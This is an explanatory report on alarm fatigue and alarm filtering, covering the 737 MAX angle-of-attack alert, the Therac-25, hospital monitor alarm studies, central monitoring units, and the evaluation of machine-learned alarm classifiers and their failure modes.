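A faulty vane can make the airspeed and altitude shown on the captain's side differ from those on the first officer's side, and Boeing wrote that the alert gave "additional context" for understanding why. In terms of situation awareness, the pilots could perceive the difference without the alert, but the alert would have helped them understand its cause.

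It is much less certain that the alert would have prevented either crash. It would have told the crew that a sensor was probably wrong, but not that software was using the reading to push the nose down. To connect the two, pilots would have needed a manual or training to tell them that the software existed and which sensors it used.

Boeing's decision to leave the fault alone also differed from the one at Guam, where controllers had too many alerts and removed nearly all of them. Nobody at Boeing had complained that this alert was a nuisance. It was missing because of a software mistake, which the company did not fix because it judged the mistake harmless. In December 2018, after the first crash, a Boeing safety review board reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion, according to Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. Boeing shared its analysis with the FAA, and the second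 crash followed a few months later.

### What changed on the MAX

In May 2019 Boeing promised a software update that would make the angle-of-attack disagree alert standard on every new MAX before the type returned to service. Airlines could activate the alert on the aircraft they already had. Boeing also stopped charging for the angle-of-attack indicator, which remained optional.

In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over the final inspection and approval of each new Boeing 737 MAX. According to The Independent, it returned part of this work to Boeing in 2025, with company and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) describes new requirements under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 for manufacturers to document their safety assessments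 and evaluate human factors. Evaluating human factors matters for alerts because an alert's value depends on how pilots respond to it.

The 2020 law affected the two MAX models that the FAA had not yet approved. The FAA cleared the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after a review of more than eight years, and the larger MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Before approving the MAX 10, it required an improved angle-of-attack system. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) lists this system among the changes made in response to the law and the NTSB's recommendations. Besides repairing the alert, the requirement improves the data that the alert and the flight controls depend on.

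Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that aircraft already in service will receive the improved system over the coming years. Until then, their pilots have to rely on a comparison of two vanes, which can show that one is wrong but not which one.

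## Hospital monitors, central monitoring rooms and alarm fatigue

The Therac-25, used in the 1980s, was a computer-controlled accelerator for treating cancer with radiation. When its software detected a problem, it could pause the treatment and display a message such as "Malfunction 54". Operators could not tell from the number what had gone wrong, or whether the patient had received too little radiation or far too much.

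When the Therac-25 paused, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed. A pause typically meant the patient had not yet received the full dose, so pressing the key was usually the right response. The machine could pause up to 40 times a day, and operators came to believe that its messages had nothing to do with patients' safety. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

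Suppose a machine pauses 20 times a day for 250 working days, and one of those 5,000 pauses follows an overdose. An operator who always presses "P" to continue is right 4,999 times. To catch the overdose, the operator needs a message that looks different from the others. Hiding the harmless pauses would have made operators less used to pauses, but the remaining message would still have been a number.

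The hospitals also lacked information after treatment. In December 1985, a woman at Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after a session, and staff continued to treat her on the machine. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until later accidents were understood.

### Many devices, each set to miss nothing

Most hospital staff get too many alarms. A patient in intensive care may be connected to a monitor, a ventilator and several pumps, each with its own alarms. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms in 40 hours in one coronary care unit, 227 from monitors and 199 from other equipment. Manufacturers and hospitals tend to set alarm limits to catch every possible emergency, because missing one can kill a patient, while one more false alarm seems to do little harm. This is reasonable for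 each device alone, but nurses hear the alarms from all of them.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. The hospital had set most of them to appear as silent text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

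Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals. They judged 88.8% of them false.

| Alarm | What the monitor reported | Alarms checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Irregular waves with no distinct beats | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least six beats in a row from the heart's lower chambers, at 100 a minute or more | 3,861 | 87% |
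| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least six such beats, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least three such beats, at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

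The same patient shows how some false alarms arise. A monitor records the heart's electrical activity from several angles, called leads. This patient's heartbeat was clear in one lead but faint in most of the others, so the software missed beats and reported that the heart had slowed or stopped. Across all patients, 91% of the false asystole alarms occurred while a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead. Software that used every lead could remove many false alarms without changing any alarm limit. Averaging several readings gave the same kind of gain in sensitivity in the pump example.

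Some alarms are accurate but call for no action, and better detection would not remove them. The most common alarm at the San Francisco hospital, which occurred 854,901 times, was for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats. In the 1960s doctors believed that these beats led to fatal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that patients given such drugs died more often than patients given a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but 24 years later the monitors were still reporting them. The San Francisco hospital had set these alarms to make no sound.

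Drew and colleagues did not want to abolish alarms for extra heartbeats, because in patients taking certain drugs these beats can precede a dangerous rhythm if the QT interval, another measurement on the electrocardiogram, has also lengthened. They proposed an alarm that would combine the two measurements.

### Slower responses

In 2010 a patient died at an American medical centre after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

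Psychology experiments had already found that people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, or to respond to them more slowly, but there was much less evidence from hospitals. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for the effect in video recordings from a children's hospital (*Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, 2015). Nurses took longer to respond to a patient's alarm when that patient had recently set off more alarms that needed no action. On the ordinary wards, about 99% of alarms needed no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015).

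The study supports the idea of alarm fatigue but cannot establish it. Bonafide called the work exploratory because the sample was too small to adjust for several influences at once. A patient with many alarms may also keep a nurse busy, which would slow her responses. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes later research from the same group, in which responses also depended on how long the nurse had been working, how serious the child's condition was and how many patients the nurse had.

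Some of the delay may be sensible, since a nurse who can see that a doctor is already at the bedside has little reason to hurry. A report by Bonafide, published by the US health-research agency AHRQ (2024), attributes alarm fatigue to learning, as staff gradually shift their attention away from alarms that carry little information. If that is right, telling nurses to be more vigilant may help only a little. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a 2026 study, response times fell by about 15% to 23% among intensive care nurses who used a simple reminder.

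The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, acted before most of this research appeared. In 2013 it named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, its term for cases of serious harm or death, as Bonafide and colleagues note. It then introduced a formal alarm safety goal in two stages, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. Hospitals had to identify their most important alarms from January 2014 and have policies for managing them from January 2016.

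The requirement still applies under a new name. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require hospitals to consider both the risk to patients if staff miss an alarm and whether the alarm adds needlessly to the noise. Each hospital must also decide who may change an alarm's limits or turn it off. A rule like this would at least have required a written policy at Guam, where nobody had documented the agreement to inhibit the altitude warning. But the goal does not limit the number of alarms or require hospitals to check what their filters have hidden.

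### Wider limits

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to change the limit that triggers them. Many alarms concern oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A clip on the finger measures it continuously, and a healthy person's reading is usually above 95%. *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (2023) reports that 41% of 1.12 million oxygen alarms were for readings of 88% or more. A limit of 88% would therefore have prevented up to 41% of the alarms.

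*Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* (Welch, Kanter and colleagues, 2015) estimated the effect of different alarm settings from 94,575 hours of readings from 3,430 patients on general wards. The table gives the projected number of oxygen alarms per patient per day for some of these settings. The delay is how long the reading must stay below the limit before the alarm sounds.

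| Delay | Limit of 89% | Limit of 87% | Limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 28.8 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| 30 seconds | 22.8 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 40 seconds | 17.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 |

With a 20-second delay, lowering the oxygen saturation limit from 89% to 85% removes 83% of the alarms. Keeping the limit at 89% and doubling the delay to 40 seconds removes only 39%. However, lowering the limit can delay the alarm for longer in a real emergency. If a patient's saturation falls by one point a minute, lowering the limit delays the alarm by four minutes, whereas doubling the delay adds 20 seconds.

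Welch and colleagues worked for a company that makes monitors, and they did not check whether any of the alarms their settings would remove had needed action. The table shows how much the settings could reduce alarms on a ward, but before choosing one, a hospital also needs to know whether it would remove alarms that staff should act on.

### Limits for one patient

An alarm limit that suits most patients can be useless for a particular one. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with atrial fibrillation, a persistent irregular heartbeat, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's standard upper limit was 130. The patient set off 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and another 15,296 for the fibrillation itself, which the staff already knew about. Together, these alarms averaged 211 an hour over a six-day stay.

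A nurse could have silenced the fibrillation alarm by raising the heart-rate limit to 150 beats a minute. But if treatment then brought the patient's heart rate down to 90, it could rise by 60 beats a minute before an alarm sounded. Drew and colleagues suggested that the monitor should prompt the nurse to raise the limit when alarms keep repeating, and to restore it when the patient improves.

Without such prompts, nurses tend to adjust the alarms that bother them, such as those that sound constantly because their limits are too narrow. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* compared 172 patients whose heart-rate limits staff had changed with 165 whose limits they had left alone. The patients with changed limits had a median of about 15 heart-rate alarms a day, compared with about 3 for the others. A limit that is too wide produces no alarms, so nobody has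 a reason to check it.

Tailoring alarm limits can work over a long period if somebody is responsible for it. One children's hospital appointed "alarm champions" to help staff fit the settings to each patient. Over ten years, the average fell 45%, from about 178 alarms per bed per day to 97, according to *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management*. The drop is hard to attribute to one cause because the hospital's patients and equipment probably changed over that time too.

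### What a short delay gains and costs

Alarm delays work because most alarm conditions are brief. Of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. For example, when a baby moves a foot and the sensor loses contact, the reading can recover before anyone could reach the cot.

Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, observed about six alarms an hour in each room. Staff acted on only 23% of them within five minutes. Pierson reports in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* that delaying alarms by 19 seconds would have removed 67% of the rest. Out of every 100 alarms, the delay would remove about 52 of the 77 that staff did not act on, leaving 48. The share of useful alarms would roughly double,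 from 23% to 48%, provided that all the useful ones last longer than 19 seconds.

With the delay, alarms for real events sound 19 seconds late. The patient still benefits if nurses respond more than 19 seconds sooner because alarms have become more believable. For example, nurses might take three minutes to reach a patient when few alarms are useful, and two minutes when half are. With the delay, help would arrive after 2 minutes 19 seconds, 41 seconds earlier than before. If nurses respond no faster to alarms, help arrives 19 seconds later than before.

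For some heart rhythms, a 30-second alarm delay is too long. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, leaving out one patient whose implanted device had stopped each episode. Only 25 episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, so a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms. Twelve lasted at least 30 seconds, and all twelve were life-threatening. With a 30-second delay, alarms would still have sounded for these twelve, but only half a minute into a cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues considered a delay of that length too extreme.

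A delay can also hide a problem that comes and goes. Suppose an alarm sounds only after a reading has been below the limit for 30 seconds, and the timer restarts whenever the reading recovers. If a patient's oxygen repeatedly drops below the limit for 25 seconds and recovers for 5, it is too low 83% of the time, but the alarm never sounds.

The best filter also depends on the measurement. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, an extra 10-second delay would have cut low-oxygen alarms by up to 42% but low blood pressure alarms by only 11%. A blood pressure cuff takes readings only occasionally, so a new one seldom arrives within ten seconds. Lowering the blood pressure limit by 5 points would have cut low blood pressure alarms by up to 68%.

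### Longer delays for milder readings

A fixed delay holds back the alarm for as long when a reading is very low as when it is slightly low. Yang, Su and colleagues tested delays that shortened as oxygen saturation fell, in a children's intensive care unit and a cardiac ward at Stanford (poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, 2022). A reading of 80% to 89% had to last 60 seconds before the alarm sounded, one of 70% to 79% had to last 30 seconds, and one of 60% to 69% had to last 15. Below 60% the alarm sounded at once. Children whose heart defects kept their normal saturation between 75% and 85% had separate settings.

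The boundaries between steps need care, because a falling reading can leave a band before that band's alarm sounds. Suppose each step has its own timer and a child's saturation falls from 90% by one point every two seconds. The child spends 20 seconds in each of the first two bands, too short to set off either alarm. The third alarm sounds 55 seconds after the fall begins, when saturation is about 62%. The Stanford settings also included a catch-all alarm with a 30-second delay for any reading between 60% and 89%, which in this example would sound at 75%. The poster does not explain how the catch-all worked alongside the 60-second delay for the mildest readings.

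Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) report the full results in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, published in the January 2025 issue of the Journal of Pediatrics. They counted alarms for a total of 1,509 patients over three four-week periods, one before the change, one after it and one two years later. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% on the cardiac ward, and the reduction lasted. Nurses reported that they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report better sleep.

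Some of the reduction came from wider limits for breathing rate rather than from the graded delays. The team changed the limits so that an alarm sounded only above 100 breaths a minute or below 3. A child breathing 90 times a minute, which is far too fast, would no longer set one off. Going by the averages in the poster, breathing alarms account for 42% of the total reduction in intensive care and 29% on the cardiac ward. The new limits are harder to defend than the delays because they nearly switch the alarm off.

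Yang and colleagues found no increase in rapid response calls, emergency transfers or "codes" (calls to resuscitate a patient), but the study may have been too small to detect one. Suppose one code occurs in every 1,000 patient-days. Each four-week period covered about 2,000 patient-days, so it would contain about two codes. If the new settings doubled the risk, a period would average about four codes, but roughly one period in four would still have two or fewer by chance.

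For safety, the poster describes a longer comparison, between the year before the change and the year after. At the same rate, each year would contain about 25 codes. A doubling to 50 would probably be noticed, but an increase of a quarter, to about 31, would look like ordinary variation. An 80% chance of detecting that smaller increase would require about 11 years of records before the change and another 11 after it. The study is therefore good evidence that the filter did not cause a disaster, but only weak evidence that it caused no harm.

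The study also had no comparison group. The first count was in the summer of 2019 and the second in the autumn of 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have differed. A hospital could get firmer evidence, without waiting for a child to come to harm, by reviewing recordings of the alarms its filter had hidden and counting how many had needed action.

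### The central monitoring room

Hospitals can also put a person between the monitor and the nurse. In a central monitoring room, technicians or nurses watch many patients' heart signals on a bank of screens and alert the ward when something needs attention. PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes hospitals where the watchers have no bedside duties, and smaller ones where intensive care nurses watch other units' monitors while caring for their own patients.

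Cleveland Clinic moved its monitoring off-site, to a central unit that watches patients who are not critically ill at the main hospital and three regional hospitals. Daniel Cantillon, who directs the unit, argued in Healio (2016) that the ordinary activity of a nursing station distracts the people assigned to watch screens there. Moving the screens removes that distraction, but the half-hour limit Bainbridge described on attention to a quiet display still applies.

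Cantillon and colleagues published results from the unit's first 13 months in JAMA in 2016. According to Cardiovascular Business, the unit received monitoring orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. That is about four per patient, or 17 a day for each nursing unit. Children's wards average between 42 and 155 monitor alarms per patient per day, according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. The patients differ, but the gap roughly indicates how many alarms a central room can keep from the ward.

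The unit detected the change in 79% of patients whose heart rate or rhythm changed in the hour before someone called the emergency team. Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016) reports that the number of monitored patients fell and cardiopulmonary arrests did not increase. Because the study included nearly 100,000 patients, it provides much stronger evidence against a large rise in harm than the Stanford study.

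The result is weaker evidence for the central room itself, because Cleveland Clinic also introduced stricter criteria at the same time for deciding which patients to monitor. Low-risk patients therefore no longer produced alarms. Either change could account for much of the result. The clinic also reports, in *Outside interest mounts, new algorithm promises scalability*, that 93% of patients survived a cardiac arrest when the central unit notified the emergency team directly. That figure excludes arrests that the technicians did not notice.

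Ward nurses don't see changes in a patient's signals that never lead to a notification. A heart rate may climb from 75 to 105 over a shift without crossing an alarm limit, and a technician watching dozens of patients may see no reason to call. A nurse who saw the trend might connect it with the patient looking pale or having stopped eating, but neither the nurse nor the technician knows that the other has relevant information.

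Separating technicians from patients also makes some false alarms harder to recognise. Drew and colleagues found that movements such as brushing teeth can look like a lethal rhythm in all but one lead, and that the clear lead was often missing from both the bedside and central displays. A nurse in the room can see that the patient is brushing their teeth, but a technician miles away has to find the clear lead or telephone the ward, which interrupts the nurse as the alarm would have done.

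If the ward keeps its own screen, a worried nurse can still look at the trace even when the central room suppresses these signals. Without that screen, the nurse depends on the technician to call, and if no call comes, the patient may be stable or the technician may have missed something. In Cantillon's study, the central monitoring unit did not detect about one in five of the changes that came before an emergency call.

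## Alarm filters learned from data

A technician in a central monitoring room looks at a patient's trace and decides whether to call the ward. A learned filter makes a similar decision using a rule that software has fitted to past alarms. People choose those alarms, decide which count as real, and set the confidence level required to hide a new alarm.

### From recorded alarms to a threshold

Developers start with recordings of the signals around each alarm, such as the heart's electrical activity and the pulse wave from a finger clip. Experts label each alarm true or false. A program called a *classifier* then finds patterns that separate the two groups and uses them to estimate the probability that each new alarm is true. The filter hides any alarm whose probability falls below a threshold.

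Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 alarms for a stopped heart. In 600 of them the pulse wave seemed to continue, and 6 of those alarms were real. In the other 400 the pulse was absent or unreadable, and 200 were real. A classifier fitted to these data would estimate a 1% chance that a new alarm is real if the pulse seems to continue, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A filter that hides alarms with less than a 2% chance of being real would hide all 600 alarms in the first group, including the 6 real ones, while one with a threshold of 0.5% would hide no alarms.

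Engineers can write a comparison like this by hand. *Reducing False Alarms in Intensive Care Units* (Huo, Wung and colleagues) describes an early program that assessed the quality of the blood pressure signal. It rejected 159 of 162 false blood pressure alarms and kept 441 of 442 true ones. A classifier can combine many more clues than anyone would think to write down. Some neural networks work directly from the raw waveforms, including one developed for ventricular tachycardia in *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). But errors in the labels used for training limit how accurate a classifier can be.

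### Labels that record what staff did

An expert can often tell from a recording whether an alarm was true, but it is harder to establish whether the alarm called for action. Kosonen (2025) notes in *Personalizing alarms for patient monitoring in hospital settings with artificial intelligence* that open hospital databases rarely contain that information. Kosonen's solution was to have a second machine-learning program supply the missing labels, but a filter trained on them would also learn that program's mistakes.

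Intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin had recorded more than 13 million alarms, while the largest hand-labelled collection its researchers found in the literature held 12,671. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, therefore used written rules to label alarms based on treatment records. A low-oxygen alarm counts as actionable if staff increased the patient's breathing support within 30 minutes, or gave or increased a relevant drug within 15 minutes. For heart rate and blood pressure alarms, only changes in drugs count. The software can label over 1,000 alarms a minute.

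Treatment records were not designed for judging whether alarms were useful. They don't link treatments to alarms, so if a nurse raises the oxygen 25 minutes after an alarm for another reason, the alarm looks useful. Turning the patient over may solve the problem, but staff document it poorly and the rules for judging alarms leave it out. Nearly 60% of the times recorded for drugs had been rounded down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounds at 10:03 and a nurse gives a drug at 10:04, the record may read 10:00, making the treatment appear to come before the alarm.

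Better records would fix most of that, but they would still show only what staff did, and staff may have been wrong. Suppose 100 alarms in a month needed treatment and nurses with alarm fatigue missed 20 of them. The rules label those 20 nonactionable. A classifier that learns the labels perfectly will hide similar alarms in future and still get a perfect test result, because the test labels come from the same rules.

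Labelling alarms by what happened to the patient can misclassify useful ones. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes how staff who act on a warning may prevent the outcome it predicted. If a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient recovers, the record shows no harm, and the alarm looks unnecessary.

An alarm correctly labelled "nonactionable" can still be useful. In van de Ruit's master's thesis, *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* (2025), nurses at a Rotterdam children's hospital said such alarms can serve as early warnings. A filter trained to show only alarms that led to immediate treatment would learn to hide them.

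### One real alarm against five false ones

Much of the research on learned filters goes back to a public competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from four hospitals in the US and Europe. They published 750 for training and kept 500 secret for the test. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers kept it only if at least two-thirds of them agreed on whether it was true or false. The test therefore left out the alarms that experts found hardest to judge, which a filter on a ward still has to classify.

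The organisers scored each entry with this formula:

Score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN)

- TP (true positives) is the number of real alarms the filter lets through.
- TN (true negatives) is the number of false alarms it hides.
- FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms it lets through.
- FN (false negatives) is the number of real alarms it hides.

Without the 5, the score would be the share of alarms the filter handled correctly. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical set of 1,000 alarms, 400 of which are real.

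| | No filter | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms hidden (TN) | 0 | 510 (85%) | 570 (95%) |
| False alarms let through (FP) | 600 | 90 | 30 |
| Real alarms hidden (FN) | 0 | 12 (3%) | 48 (12%) |
| Real alarms let through (TP) | 400 | 388 | 352 |
| Share handled correctly | 40% | 90% | 92% |
| Challenge score | 40% | 86% | 77% |

The aggressive filter handles more alarms correctly than the cautious one, but it hides 48 real events instead of 12. With a weight of 5 on each hidden event, it scores well below the cautious filter.

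A weight of five is still low for a hidden emergency. If the cautious filter hid one more real alarm and five more false ones, its score would rise slightly. The engineer in the earlier pump example considered one missed fault as bad as 400 false alarms. At any weight above about 105, showing every alarm would score better than using either filter. The weight therefore determines both whether a hospital should use the filter and where it should set the threshold.

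A very high weight also has a drawback, because the formula counts every alarm shown as answered. A nurse who hears 600 false alarms may miss more than 12 of the 400 real ones.

The organisers needed one number to rank the entries. A hospital can use different weights for different types of alarm, since hiding an alarm for a stopped heart is worse than hiding one for a fast heartbeat. It can also vary the weights by ward, since a nurse at the bedside may notice a problem that a nurse farther away would miss. The clinicians responsible for the patients should choose the weights, ideally using a table like this one with their own ward's counts. A software company can calculate the table, but it does not bear the consequences of a missed alarm in the same way.

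The best entry that used only signals from before the alarm scored 81.39%, and the best that could also use the next 30 seconds scored 85.04%. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winners hid 88% of false alarms and 8% of real ones without the extra time, and 80% of false alarms and 1% of real ones with it. Waiting 30 seconds therefore prevented most of the dangerous mistakes, in which a real alarm is hidden, but Drew and colleagues had considered a delay that long too extreme for ventricular tachycardia.

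*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a 2022 review, notes that all the solutions to the challenge used the same 1,250 recordings. Researchers who keep adjusting their methods to one small collection may produce filters that work better on those recordings than on new patients.

### Tests on recorded alarms

Recent results vary widely. In the preprint *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a neural network on a newer collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms. Ramachandran's single-author preprint *SigmaMedStat* (2026) used 498 recordings from the 2015 challenge. Van de Ruit tried four kinds of classifier on alarms from 26 children.

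| | Alarms tested | False or nonactionable alarms hidden | Real or actionable alarms hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Yasaei | 482 | 75% | 1.5% |
| Ramachandran | 498 | 85% | 41% |
| van de Ruit | From 26 children | 51–70% | 51–64% |

Ramachandran's main result is an AUC of 0.822, which means the filter would rate a randomly chosen real alarm as more likely to be real than a randomly chosen false one about 82% of the time. But at the threshold Ramachandran used, the filter missed 65 of 158 real alarms. The challenge's formula gives these results a score of about 50%. Ramachandran acknowledges that the filter is not good enough to use alone.

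Even this result may overstate how well the classifier works. Ramachandran checked that no recording appeared in both training and testing, but the challenge data can include several alarms from one patient, and an alarm is easier to classify when the classifier has trained on others from the same patient.

Van de Ruit's best classifier did no better than chance. In the thesis, Van de Ruit attributes this to the small number of labelled alarms, labels made after the event and missing clinical context. A negative result from 26 patients does not show that the approach must fail in children, but it does show how much harder it is for a filter to predict whether staff will need to act than whether a signal is genuine.

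Syed and Yasaei have the strongest result of the three. Their filter can show an alarm, hide it or put it aside for review. They chose its threshold so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the alarms it hides should be real. In the worst of three training runs, the filter hid 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 real ones.

The limit applies to the share of hidden alarms that are real, but the share of all real alarms that the filter hides can be higher. Syed and Yasaei also tested a looser limit of 10% in repeated runs on the whole collection. Only about 7% of the hidden alarms were real, well within the limit, but the filter hid 16% of all real alarms. With a 5% limit, it hid about 2% of them. A hospital offered a filter with such a guarantee should ask for both figures.

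Guaranteeing that a filter rarely hides real alarms also takes a lot of labelled data. If a filter with one fixed threshold hides 59 alarms in a test and none is real, that is just enough for 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the alarms it hides are real. But someone who tries many settings is likely to find one that passes by luck. Syed and Yasaei tried 885, and correcting for that many attempts raises the required number of hidden alarms from 59 to 191, still with none real. They estimate that a filter chosen from 885 settings would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to meet the 5% limit reliably, compared with the 1,555 they had for the purpose. When they tried fewer settings, the filter passed a stricter check on separate data in 8 of 15 runs instead of 1.

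Finally, the guarantee holds only on average, so the filter could meet its limit overall while exceeding it for patients whose finger clip had fallen off. About 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse signal. Of those that the filter hid, 7.5% were real, compared with 2.9% of the hidden alarms when all the signals were present.

### Filters in use

There is much less evidence from working hospitals. The 58% reduction in Catalyst by Wellstar's *CalmWave's pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms* came from past data, although the title attributes it to a pilot. Wellstar, a US hospital group, then invested in CalmWave, the company behind the software, and began a pilot in a cardiac intensive care unit in December 2024. The announcement is also weak evidence because it comes from an investor, and the figure does not show how nurses or patients fared with the alarms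 hidden.

Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, a learned filter already in wide use, works on heart monitors inserted under the skin, which send recordings to a clinic. It checks recorded pauses in the heartbeat and episodes of atrial fibrillation, and hides from clinicians the ones it classifies as false. Its developers trained it on more than a million recordings labelled by experts. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* compared monitors that had the filter with other models from Medtronic and its competitors, using data from 140 US clinics between 2022 and 2024.

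The main outcomes were the number of nonactionable alerts, clinics' workload and staffing costs, none of which would show whether the filter had hidden a real episode. Differences between the monitors could also explain part of any reduction. A clinic reviewing recordings from patients at home also has more time than a filter in intensive care, which must decide within seconds.

### Learning accidents from a simulator

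Hospitals have plenty of real alarms to learn from, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that engineers have to train their filters on simulated ones. Researchers have run a generic simulator of a pressurised-water reactor through common incidents, which set off alarms operators would expect, and added malfunctions that set off unexpected ones. Neural networks trained on the resulting signals correctly filtered many of the expected alarms.

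EPRI's list of the alarms to expect after a reactor trip serves the same purpose as a neural network, and an engineer can read it. The network can also use timing and readings such as pressure and temperature, so it might detect that a familiar alarm has come too late. But it has been trained only on the incidents that someone chose to simulate.

Suppose the backup pump in the earlier feedwater example takes ten seconds to reach full flow, so the alarm for low auxiliary flow comes on briefly every time the simulated main pump trips. The network learns to classify this alarm as expected. If the training simulations never included a closed valve behind a running pump, the network may still classify the alarm as expected when a closed valve blocks the flow, and so hide the one alarm that needs immediate attention.

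A fault that the simulator leaves out can also resemble one it includes. The network might match a new kind of leak to the most similar incident in its training data, hide the alarms that fit that incident and leave operators with a misleading set of alarms. Simulated signals are also usually cleaner than real ones, so a network may do worse with worn sensors and noisy cables. Testing it on more runs of the same simulator would not reveal any of these problems.

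### When the ward changes and the filter doesn't

A hospital filter can fail after years of good results because the patients or equipment have changed. Suppose a ward uses the cautious filter from the table, which hides 522 of every 1,000 alarms, 12 of them real. That is 2.3% of the hidden alarms, below a limit of 5%. The hospital then buys better electrodes, which prevent many false alarms, so 700 of every 1,000 alarms are now real. The filter still hides 85% of the false alarms (255) and 3% of the real ones (21), but 7.6% of the hidden alarms are now real, which is over the limit.

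A new monitor or a software update can also alter the waveforms. Syed and Yasaei's data came from three manufacturers' monitors, but the published collection does not identify the manufacturer for each alarm, so nobody can use it to check whether a filter works worse on one brand.

Ideally, a filter would stop hiding alarms when the signals were unfamiliar or damaged. Syed and Yasaei trained a separate score for a similar purpose. When they added a slow drift to the signals, the score fell sharply, while the estimated probability that the alarm was real barely changed. But using the score to decide which alarms to hide did not improve the results, even on deliberately damaged recordings.

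Faults in a learned filter are hard to find. If a written rule hides too many flow alarms, an engineer can read the rule and narrow it. Syed and Yasaei's network, by contrast, contains almost 15 million fitted numbers, and its mistakes can't be traced to any single one. Engineers usually retrain the network with more examples, which may also change its decisions about other alarms. Nurses and operators have no practical way to predict which alarms the network will hide.

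Retraining also depends on feedback that the filter cuts off. A nurse who never hears an alarm is unlikely to treat the patient because of it. Under rules like the Charité's, that alarm will usually count as nonactionable because no treatment followed. The next version of the filter is then trained on this label as if hiding the alarm had been correct, so each round of training can make the same mistake look better supported.

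*AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* (2024) describes a system at Mount Sinai that has a related gap, although it predicts which patients will deteriorate and does not filter alarms. Intensive care doctors visit the 15 patients with the highest scores each day, and their assessments help to retrain the system. These visits can correct scores that were too high, but they give no information about patients who scored too low to be visited.

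### Checking the alarms nobody heard

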